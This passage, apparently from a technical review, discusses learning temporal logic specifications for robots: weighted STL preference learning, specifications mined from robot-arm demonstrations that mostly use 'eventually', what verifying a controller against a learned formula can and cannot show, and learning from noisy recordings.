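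Karagulle and colleagues then paired legal drives with illegal ones at the stop sign, using one participant's data. The standard methods, trained only on legal drives, ranked the legal drive higher in 40 and 31 per cent of the pairs. After also training on 50 mixed pairs, they reached 87 and 100 per cent. Weighted STL always scored 100 per cent, as its arithmetic guarantees. The guarantee covers only what is in the hand-written rule, so learning the weights cannot add a condition that the rule's author forgot.

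The 2023 paper left the controller to future work. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, generated robot paths that reflected even small changes in preference, and learned weights from real Formula 1 race data. The method finds the best weights instead of sampling them. Taking logarithms turns each product of a weight and a robustness value into a sum, which a standard solver can handle. Logarithms need positive numbers, so the method first removes the parts whose sign differs from that of the overall result. Those parts can't affect the result, whatever their weights.

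### Recent robot controllers

In much of the recent work on robots that follow temporal logic, the user supplies the formula. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) uses a given formula to evaluate behaviours a robot has already learned, and several of the systems it builds on also take the formula as input.

Luo and colleagues learned a specification from 30 demonstrations of a robot arm moving an object past three obstacles. For each phase of the movement and each obstacle, their program listed relations such as "the arm is to the right of the obstacle", combined with F or G. It discarded any that even one demonstration violated and kept the two with the highest robustness.

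This ranking favours F, which is easier to satisfy than G. In the final specification, 11 of the 12 relations use F. They require the arm to be beside or above an obstacle at some moment, which does not stop it from hitting the obstacle at another. The only relation that rules out a collision is the one with G, "always to the right of obstacle 1" in the second phase, and it applies only to that obstacle.

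Luo and colleagues tested planning with a handwritten formula instead of this specification. The formula required the robot to avoid the obstacles throughout and eventually reach the goal. They found that trajectories that satisfied it were not always good, and suggest adding goals such as smooth motion. All of these tests ran on a computer. Among the controllers in this section that use learned formulas, only the one by Xu and colleagues has run on real machines.

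### What verification against a learned formula shows

Verification aims to prove that a system satisfies a formula. Model checking, as Manganaris and colleagues describe it, either confirms the formula for every run of a model of the system or returns a run that violates it. Falsification can only do the second. Either way, the result is about the formula and the model. Whether it says anything about the actual requirement depends on how the two are related:

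| Learned formula | If the system satisfies it | If the system violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter than the requirement | The system meets the requirement | The system may still meet the requirement |
| Looser than the requirement | The system may still break the requirement | The system breaks the requirement |
| Stricter in some ways, looser in others | Nothing follows | Nothing follows |

The robot formula from Liu and colleagues is looser than the task because it omits the obstacle. Proving that a controller satisfies it from every starting point would show that the robot always visits C and at least one of A and B, but not that it avoids the obstacle. The formula may also be too strict, if its circles are smaller than the real regions. A formula mined from simulations of a controller describes what the controller already does, so proving it would not show that this behaviour is right.

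Faulty recordings can also distort the learned formula. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) studies this for LTL, where a recording lists which events are true at each step. The method assumes that up to k entries in each recording may be wrong. If the recording is "a, then b" and k is 1, there are five candidates for what really happened, including "nothing, then b" and "a, then a and b together". The formula must agree with at least one candidate for each recording, apart from a permitted share of errors. Formulas learned this way were closer to the true ones than those from an existing method that treats the recordings as correct.

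An engineer who can write down a requirement can test whether the learned formula guarantees it by using a planner to search for a trajectory that satisfies the formula but violates the requirement. For the robot, this would be a path that visits B and C but passes through the obstacle. If such a path exists, the engineer can add the missing rule with "and", as Xu and colleagues did for their moving obstacles, and verify the combined formula. This does not help with requirements that nobody has written down. Someone has to notice that the formula omits them, which participants in both STL reading experiments often failed to do.
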